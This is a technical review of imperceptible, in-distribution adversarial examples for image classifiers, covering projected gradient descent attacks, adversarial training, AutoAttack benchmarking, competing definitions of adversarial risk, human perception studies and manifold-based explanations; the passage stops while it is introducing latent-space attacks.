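# Imperceptible in-distribution adversarial examples and whether defences can remove them

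## Adversarial examples and what it would mean to remove them

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong, even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right and has the same correct answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, an attacker can change the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to notice, so that a network that had classified the picture correctly now labels it "ostrich".

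Some of these altered pictures contain a faint noise that no camera would record. Others, called in-distribution adversarial examples, are pictures that the source of the training data could have produced. These are harder to explain away, because a model that has learned its task should cope with the kind of input it was trained on. Three questions about them are easily confused: whether a given model has such errors, whether every model must have them, and whether any known method removes them. Finding them in one network doesn't show that every network must have them, and even if every defence so far had failed, that would not prove that none can work.

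Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, date the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004. Work on tiny changes to images began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. In networks for handwritten digits and for photographs, they found an altered version of every sample that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single fast calculation, which made it practical to generate such images during training and teach the network to resist them.

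### The classifier and its error set

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, $x$ is a list of 3,072 pixel values. The data distribution $D$ is the probability law that generates pairs of inputs and correct labels $(x, y)$. For photographs, nobody can write $D$ down. It stands for the whole process that produced the training set and would produce more pictures like those in it, including the cameras and the people choosing the pictures.

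Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model puts less confidence in the correct label. The developers then try the model on a test set of fresh examples from the same source. The share of these examples that the model mislabels estimates its test error, which is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from $D$.

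The error set $E$ is the set of inputs from the distribution that the model misclassifies. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attach two numbers to it. One is its probability,

$$\mu(E) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in E],$$

which is just the test error. The other is the average distance $d(E)$ from a random input to the nearest member of $E$. Ford and colleagues use "error set" more widely, for every point in the input space that the model gets wrong, including points that no process would ever produce as data. A model can have an empty error set in the narrow sense and plenty of errors in the wide one, and a good deal of the disagreement about adversarial examples turns on which of the two somebody has in mind.

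### Attack and defence as optimisation

An attacker starts from a correctly classified $x$ and adds a change $\delta$. A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the usual one the limit on the change is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which applies to the size of $\delta$ in some norm. The most common choice, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value; the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. All the points within $\epsilon$ of $x$ make up the epsilon ball around $x$. On CIFAR-10 the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball; whether people can see such a change is a separate matter. The attack is then a maximisation:

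$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The attacker looks for the point in the ball where the model does worst, and succeeds if the label there is wrong.

How well this search goes depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines white-box access as knowing the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw when it runs. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs.

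Projected gradient descent is the standard white-box method. It begins at $x$ or at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, a projection $\Pi$ returns it to the nearest point inside, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm means trimming each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Then the cycle repeats:

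$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps, continuing until the search converged. (The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss.) The single calculation used by Goodfellow and colleagues amounts to one large step of the same kind.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

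$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, the procedure takes a batch of training images, runs projected gradient descent against the current network to alter them, and makes an ordinary training update on the altered images with their original labels. It repeats this for the next batch, using the updated network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen the effect with their one-step attack on handwritten digits, which fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time and a network trained on such images 17.9% of the time. Against stronger, many-step attacks, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

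A small inner maximum for every input would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model. But training only approximates this maximum, using the changes an attack finds for the training images, so a trained network may not have this guarantee.

### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change:

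$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[f(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\right].$$

Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally impractical. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for defences, that for the standard norms the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Evaluators instead run attacks and count how often they succeed. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed one proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certification methods, which prove for some inputs that no allowed change can work, give a lower bound, though often a far too pessimistic one.

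The gap can be large for trivial reasons. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the network's confidence in the winning label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and projected gradient descent has nothing to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model with much the same problem. Dividing its scores by a constant, which also changed none of its decisions, was enough to make the attack work.

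Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the inputs that survived the earlier ones. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. RobustBench adopted it as its standard test. The accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

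### The puzzle

A network can have both a low test error and a low robust accuracy, because the inputs it gets wrong can lie very close to ordinary images yet rarely arise by chance. One small digit classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues mislabelled 1.64% of test images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on those images.

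A model can have low test error even if almost every input lies near one it gets wrong, because test error measures the total probability of the errors, not their location. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which have zero total length but appear in every interval of the number line. They suggested that adversarial examples might likewise be improbable yet lie near almost every input, but said they did not really know how often such examples occur.

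In-distribution adversarial examples cannot be explained by saying that the altered images fall outside the data distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned towards that explanation of adversarial examples, arguing that a network does well on naturally occurring data and fails at points that have little probability under the distribution. If that were the full explanation, the test error and the nearby errors would concern different populations of inputs, and it would be unsurprising if success with one did not carry over to the other. But in-distribution adversarial examples belong to $E$ itself, so the puzzle is how a set with so little probability can come so close to so many inputs.

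### Five things "removed" can mean

A claim that a defence removes adversarial examples, or that none can, may refer to any of at least five conditions. Published successes and impossibility results often don't conflict because they concern different conditions. For an artificial task in which the inputs lie on two concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model wrong on a small constant fraction of inputs has an error near most inputs. The same paper reports a network that solves the task with no errors. The theorem rules out removing the nearby errors while the model still gets that fraction wrong, but it doesn't rule out removing all errors.

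That perfect network makes no errors anywhere in the distribution, so $E$ is empty and, by definition, there are no in-distribution adversarial examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, accordingly treat adversarial examples on the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface on which they assume the data lie, as ordinary generalisation errors, which test error already counts. Gilmer and colleagues could verify from the network's parameters that it made no errors on the spheres. No such check exists for photographs, where a perfect test score shows only that errors are rare. Even a model with an empty error set could still fail on altered images from outside the distribution.

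Mądry and colleagues instead aim for no errors within $\epsilon$ of any typical input. This goal is stricter than an empty error set in that it covers the whole ball, including points the distribution could never produce, but weaker in that the model may still mislabel rare and peculiar inputs far from the typical ones. It also applies only to the stated norm and budget. Ford and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks remain sensitive to changes slightly larger than the ones they trained on.

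Most reported progress is more modest. Defences leave errors near fewer inputs, which raises robust accuracy, or move the errors somewhat farther away on average. The catalogue in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) runs to 2024, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model it lists labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore still turned a right answer into a wrong one for roughly 18 in every 100 images.

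A defence might also leave errors in place but make them too hard to find. Mądry and colleagues aim to train a model so that it has no adversarial examples "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily", and they compare the weaker goal to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around an image and kept reaching nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. How easily errors can be found also depends on what the attacker knows. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks kept more than 64% against attackers without access to it. This kind of removal is the easiest to claim by mistake.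 Athalye and colleagues examined defences that seemed robust because their gradients were a poor guide for the search, and broke most of them by changing the search. They point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack will work.

Finally, a system may reject an adversarial example instead of labelling it. A detector beside the classifier refuses suspicious inputs, and the defence succeeds if every altered input is either labelled correctly or refused, without too many refusals of unaltered inputs. The detector doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, so detection can succeed even when the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that the changes AutoAttack makes at a budget of 8/255 are so easy to detect that a detector would stop almost all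 of them. But AutoAttack targets only the classifier. An attacker with white-box access also knows about the detector and can search for a change that gets past both.

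## What counts as imperceptible

"Imperceptible" usually refers to what people can perceive, so an altered image may qualify even if software flags it easily. Researchers use the word in at least three senses. It can mean that a person cannot tell the altered image from the original. It can mean that a person may notice a difference, such as graininess, but gives both images the same label. Or it can mean only that the change is small compared with the typical distance between data points, which is a test that doesn't involve people.

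The customary budget of 8/255 often fails the strictest of these tests. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird pictures and asked whether each had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs in five versions each: the original and adversarial versions with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, but recognised more than 80% of the images altered by 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for. The pictures were also 224 pixels square, so the figure may not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels square. Few researchers run such a check before calling a change imperceptible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a brain-imaging study, did use a pilot experiment to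 confirm that its changes were below the threshold at which people notice noise.

An adversarial example can be visibly altered, as long as its true label stays the same. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible by definition.

The comparison with distances between data points is the easiest to make precise. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, roughly a seventh of that. A classifier could therefore give one constant answer throughout the ball around every training image without contradicting a single training label. But this concerns only the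 images that happen to be in the collection. It doesn't guarantee that every point in the ball around a picture of a horse still looks like a horse. (Some theorists compare the change with the image itself: *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states its limit for CIFAR-10 as a tenth of the image's norm.)

### Where a pixel limit goes wrong

A norm bound is a proxy for all three senses of "imperceptible". It is easy to compute and lets laboratories compare results, but it can exclude harmless changes and allow harmful ones.

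Suppose a photograph shows an awning with dark stripes of pixel value 30 and bright stripes of pixel value 230. If the camera moves just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the values along the edges of the stripes change by 200, 25 times the usual limit of 8. Nobody would notice, yet the new picture lies far outside the ball defined by that limit. Searches over camera positions and lighting include changes like this, which a pixel limit rules out.

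*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite failure. Replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by an $\ell_2$ length of 19, but random noise of the same length was invisible. A model that ignores every change of that length will also ignore the pineapple, and a model that reacts to some of them may react to the noise.

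Tramèr and colleagues then measured how this affects a defence, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program altered each of 100 digits towards a similar-looking digit of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 37% of its digits, and the changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. One published model came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of this size. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was sound, but the model was wrong because it kept the same label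 when the digit had become a different one.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks can make images lose their original label even at the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, about a thirteenth of 0.4. AutoAttack fooled their most robust CIFAR-10 model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those altered images. An image kept its original label if two of the four raters chose it, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images had lost their label. Excluding them raises the model's measured robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

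Three raters from the team that built the model are weak evidence for an exact figure, and some of these tiny pictures are hard to read even unaltered. Still, the raters' average accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions. They did not check the 7,371 images on which the model kept its answer, where a change of label would have made that answer wrong, as on the digits. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect for another defence on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories. Attacks within 8/255 that fooled the model "not infrequently" changed what people saw too, but the note gives no count.

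Tramèr and colleagues identify an obstacle to the natural remedy, which is to replace the norm with a better measure of visual similarity. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image lies closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled picture per class and choosing the nearest. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task. The condition is very demanding, since it requires a close-up of a black cat to be nearer to every other cat than to any dog. A measure that ranked small changes sensibly, but not large ones, could fail this condition and still improve on pixel limits. But if it also marked exactly where the label changes around each image, it would again contain the solution to the classification task.

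### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Once a change within the budget can alter the true label, "the attack succeeded" no longer has one meaning. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the model's answer on the altered input. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input $x$ has some $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ for which

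$$\begin{aligned}
\text{error region:} \quad & f(x') \neq c(x'),\\
\text{prediction change:} \quad & f(x') \neq f(x),\\
\text{corrupted instance:} \quad & f(x') \neq c(x).
\end{aligned}$$

Under the error-region definition, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if the model's prediction differs from the true label of $x'$ itself. Diochnos and colleagues find this definition implicit in the work of Gilmer and colleagues on spheres. They trace the prediction-change definition to Szegedy and colleagues. It requires only that the model's prediction changes between the original input $x$ and $x'$, whether or not either prediction is correct. The corrupted-instance definition treats $x'$ as a damaged copy of $x$, so the model is wrong if its prediction on $x'$ differs from the true label of $x$. Mądry and colleagues train models to avoid this kind of error, and the usual robust accuracy is one minus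 the risk under this definition.

If no change within the budget alters the true label, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the model is also right on every original input, all three definitions agree. The definitions differ near the boundary between classes. For example, suppose each input is a single brightness value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose true label is "bright" from 0.5 upwards and "dark" below. A flawed model puts this boundary at 0.6, and the attacker may move the value by up to 0.05.

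| Model | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 0.6 (flawed) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Line at 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The flawed model is wrong on all values from 0.5 up to 0.6. An attacker can reach this range from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65, so the error-region risk is 0.20. The model's answer changes only at its own threshold of 0.6, so prediction change covers the values from 0.55 to 0.65. The corrupted-instance risk covers 0.5 to 0.65, which includes the values the model already gets wrong and those an attacker can push below 0.6.

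Changing a value from 0.48 to 0.52 turns it from truly dark to truly bright, but the flawed model still classifies it as dark. This is a mistake under the error-region definition but correct under the other two. When the value changes from 0.52 to 0.48, the perfect model correctly switches from "bright" to "dark", but the other two definitions count this as a mistake.

The gap can be much wider than in this example. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that accept a string of random bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires two particular bits and the learned rule requires those two and eighteen more. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about ten bit flips on average, because about half of its twenty bits start at 0, so the rule looks robust by the prediction-change measure. But producing a mistake takes at most three flips. Setting the two bits in the true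 rule to 1 makes the correct answer "accept", and the learned rule nearly always still rejects.

What a defence can achieve depends on which definition is used. A perfect classifier has no adversarial risk under the error-region definition, but under the other two, any classifier that is right on the original inputs still has some risk if some of those inputs lie within the budget of the true boundary. An impossibility result that rests on that fact describes the boundary rather than a flaw in the model. Some benchmark failures also don't reflect a flaw in the model. On 39% of the 727 images that had lost their original label, the network studied by Bartoldson and colleagues gave the same "wrong" answer as most of the human raters, which means the network was right if the raters correctly identified what those images now show.

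The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires a true label for every altered image. The other two definitions require only the model's predictions and the labels already in the test set, and Diochnos and colleagues accept that they can serve as approximations when the true label of $x'$ is unavailable.

### Whether the same changes affect people

People seem to recognise objects despite faint noise, which suggests that robust vision is possible and that networks merely lack it. Elsayed and colleagues argued that if the brain could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would show that a similar mechanism is possible in machines. They then tested whether the brain does resist such examples.

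The researchers could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they attacked ten networks at once and hoped that the resulting images would also fool people. A blurring step in front of each network imitated the eye's poor resolution away from the centre of gaze. The 38 subjects saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". In the main test, the changes went up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible but, the researchers judged, too little to alter what the picture shows. As a control, some pictures carried the same noise pattern upside down, which had almost no effect on networks.

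Of the 35 subjects who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the upside-down control. In another condition, the changes were slightly larger, at up to 40 steps, and neither answer was correct. For example, subjects might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the attack's target label more often than chance.

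People make mistakes even on unaltered pictures when they see them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most informative version, the photograph showed neither of the two categories in question. The researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked some questions about cats and others about trucks. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, and in all three they tended to choose the same images as the networks. Even at 2 steps this tendency was statistically reliable, though small. People chose the predicted image 52%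 of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make the images chose the predicted image 85.3% of the time.

A two-point lean in a forced choice is not misclassification. Participants chose which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat, and neither answer meant mistaking an omelette for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single altered image and asked for its label, people made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. An older dispute calls for the same caution, because it concerns whether people can guess a machine's mistakes, not whether they make them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess what label a machine will give to a fooling image, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for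 factors such as superficial features and the answers offered.

Human vision is good evidence that a system can keep labelling images the same way despite changes that make ordinary networks fail. It is weaker evidence of robustness in the sense used for machines, because people have been tested only with attacks designed on other systems. A network that withstands such attacks often fails against an attacker who knows its weights. Elsayed and colleagues left open the possibility that even people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to images that nobody yet knows how to make.

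*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes designed on ordinary networks left people's labels stable, while equally small changes designed on adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted them and could steer people towards a chosen category. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that images generated at the border between two categories, such as frog and turtle, can also steer individual people's answers.

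It is hard to say whether the people in these experiments made mistakes. If most viewers with plenty of time see a different animal after the change, they may be right, because the change may have altered the true label. Elsayed and colleagues expected this difficulty, and wrote that fooling people without a time limit would require a better source of truth than asking people what they see. The label of a photograph can be checked against the object that was in front of the camera, but an image made by adjusting pixels has no such object to check.

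## What counts as lying in the data distribution

An altered picture is in-distribution if the source of the training data could have produced it. Nobody can specify that source exactly for photographs, so researchers use at least five substitutes that they can check. These give different answers for rare pictures, noisy pictures and pictures from imperfect image generators.

### Five readings of "in-distribution"

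The most permissive reading relies on the support of the distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce at all, however seldom. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* makes this precise with a generator $g$, a function that turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image. The in-distribution robustness of an image $x = g(z)$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer and leaves a picture the generator can produce:

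$$r_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{r} \|g(z+r) - x\| \quad \text{such that } f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x).$$

Unconstrained robustness allows any picture at all:

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

The search for $r_{\text{in}}$ varies latent vectors but minimises the distance between images. The unconstrained search can also reach every image that this search can, so $r_{\text{unc}}$ is never larger than $r_{\text{in}}$. Both measure the distance to a change in prediction, regardless of the true label.

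The gap between the two can be wide. The same paper used a learned generator with 100 latent numbers to imitate CIFAR-10, and attacked a standard network on the images. For the most vulnerable quarter of them, $r_{\text{in}}$ was at most 0.59% of the average length of an image, while $r_{\text{unc}}$ was at most 0.02%, about thirty times less. Adversarial training raised the unconstrained figure tenfold and the in-distribution figure by only 40%. (These distances come from attacks, so the true ones may be smaller.)

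Stutz and colleagues require the altered image to lie on the data manifold and to keep its true label. By their definition, $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y',$$

where $p$ is the true distribution. In other words, $y$ must still be the most probable label of the altered image. A picture that has become a genuine member of another class doesn't count.

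Another definition counts an image as in-distribution if its probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume, exceeds some threshold. PixelDefend, an early defence, relies on the finding that adversarial examples have low likelihood under a generative model. A density threshold excludes very unlikely images that are within the support, but someone has to choose the threshold. Also, if the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, the distribution has no ordinary density in pixel space, because the surface has no volume.

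Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by writing a program to generate the data. The program has a few settings, such as the letter, the font and the angle of rotation, and the experimenters fix the allowed values for each. An image is in-distribution if some combination of allowed values produces it. Searches over camera positions and lighting in computer-rendered scenes use this definition, which is exact but applies only to artificial data.

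Under the last reading, a batch of attacked inputs lies in the distribution if its statistics match those of natural inputs. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes attacks meant to meet this criterion for tables of records, where the altered rows should preserve the correlations between columns as well as the distribution of each column. The correlations matter because a record can be impossible even if each entry is common, as with a 20-year-old who has 30 years of employment.

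*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually more than 90%. This set differs from the data distribution because it depends on the network and can include images that no data source would produce. A confident classification is therefore not evidence that an image is in-distribution.

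The readings disagree on awkward cases:

| Reading | A border pixel that is always black turns grey | A possible but absurdly rare picture | A learned generator replaces the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Out | In | Admits some impossible pictures, misses some real ones |
| Manifold, true label kept | Out | In | The same errors, and the label may be wrong |
| Density above a threshold | Out | Usually out | Depends on the generator's density |
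| Known generator | Out | In, if every setting is within range | Does not arise |
| Matching batch | Shows only if many inputs share the change | Hidden among ordinary pictures | Does not arise if the comparison uses real data |

Stutz and colleagues use the example of a border pixel. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels never vary, so an attack that changes one produces an image with zero probability. This conclusion depends on the data being perfectly clean. If the scanner had added Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, any pixel could have taken any value and the support would include every possible image.

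A density threshold would admit pictures that almost never occur, so density doesn't solve the problem of rare pictures as neatly as the table suggests. Suppose somebody adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each of the 3,600 pixels of a small image. The result typically lies about $0.08 \times \sqrt{3600} = 4.8$ from the original. The original has the highest density of any possible outcome, but practically no draw will land within even 0.15 of it, because there is so much more volume farther out.

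Stutz and colleagues' learned generator produced some letters that were misshapen in ways the true source would not allow. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves that its limits on robustness still hold, on average, when the generator only approximates the true distribution, provided a term is added for the mismatch. But this extended result covers only unconstrained robustness, so it no longer guarantees that the nearby errors are in-distribution.

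### Whether one image can be out of distribution

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, so such a run, though improbable, can't by itself show that the coin is unfair. But they accept that adversarial examples as a group come from a different distribution than the training data, because models fail on them much more often.

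However, a batch of inputs can fail to match the data distribution even if every input in it came from that distribution. For example, the test images that a model gets wrong were all drawn from it, but as a group they have an error rate of 100% and look nothing like a random sample. An attacker also selects for errors, so a batch of attacked inputs would look abnormal even if the data source could have produced every one of them. Conversely, a batch with one impossible picture among 10,000 natural ones will pass most statistical tests. Matching the distribution as a batch is a sensible requirement for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it is a poor definition of an in-distribution adversarial example.

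Kindermans and Staats instead ask a question that applies to a single image, which is whether it still lies on the data manifold after the change. This has a yes-or-no answer when the manifold is known, but nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs. Lenses distort pictures in different ways and compression leaves traces, so it is hard to say which small irregularities a real photograph could contain.

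### Why ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues tested this on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts within fixed ranges. They attacked ordinary networks with projected gradient descent in pixel space, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the nearest image that the program behind FONTS could make with the same letter and typeface.

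The picture on the manifold nearest to the adversarial example was almost always the original test image. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the change, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, where the manifold is unknown, it was approximated near each image by the flat space through that image's 50 nearest neighbours, and the changes were again nearly perpendicular.

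Their explanation is that a well-trained network has almost the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near a training image, so moving along the manifold changes the loss very little. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it must point almost straight out of the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold too. The argument is only approximate, because if the loss were exactly constant along the manifold, there would be no errors there to find.

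The measurements show that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, which is enough to count them as outside the data distribution. The right angle doesn't show that attacks favour directions off the manifold more than chance would, because random noise would also be almost perpendicular to it. With the letter and font fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a space of 784 pixels, so on average only 6/784 of the noise's squared length would lie along the surface. On EMNIST, random noise would end up at a distance from the 50-dimensional approximation equal to about 97% of its own length.

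Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture images as lying on a thin, nearly flat sheet inside a much larger space. Training evaluates the decision boundary only by how it classifies images on the sheet. They claim that training tends to produce a boundary that runs along the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. This is easier to find than a boundary that winds through the sheet between every cluster of cats and every cluster of dogs. A short step up or down from the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small, and also why they look like noise, since a change that moves a cat image off the sheet need not make it look like a dog.

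To test the model, Shamir and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise. They divided the length of each change by the length of its component along the manifold, so a higher ratio means the change is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. For artificial images that depended nonlinearly on 128 latent numbers, the ratio was about 33 in one case and 18 in another, compared with about 5 for random noise. When the images depended linearly on the latent numbers, the ratio was 1 and the attack stayed within the manifold, so training does not always produce dimples.

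The results for real images are less decisive. Here the researchers estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. They then ran projected gradient descent, keeping every step on the estimated manifold, and compared the average distance this attack needed with the average for an unconstrained attack.

| Dataset | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for the attack | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to unconstrained |
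|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

The attack was more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise only on CIFAR-10. It was less perpendicular than noise on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Shamir and colleagues note that the autoencoder may overestimate the manifold's dimension. This would make the attack's ratio too low, but it would also lower the ratio for noise. The last two columns nearly agree, and they would agree exactly for a network that responded linearly to small changes, so the second experiment adds little independent support. Whatever the cause, errors on the manifold are still several times farther away than errors off it.

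Some of these on-manifold changes also altered the true label. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that one turned a 7 into a figure that looks like a 9 to people. Under the definition Stutz and colleagues use, classifying that figure as a 9 is not an error.

More recently, *GeoDetect* (2026) found a similar departure inside CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, where attacks push the internal representations of images in directions rarely seen with unaltered images. The manifold of these representations differs from that of the pictures themselves, because a plausible photograph could still have an unusual representation.

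### Errors that stay on the manifold

If all adversarial examples lay off the manifold, the in-distribution kind would not exist. Stutz and colleagues looked for it by moving the attack into latent space. Their method converts an image into its latent vector $z$, changes that vector by a small amount $\zeta$, and decodes the result into a new picture:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta), y).$$

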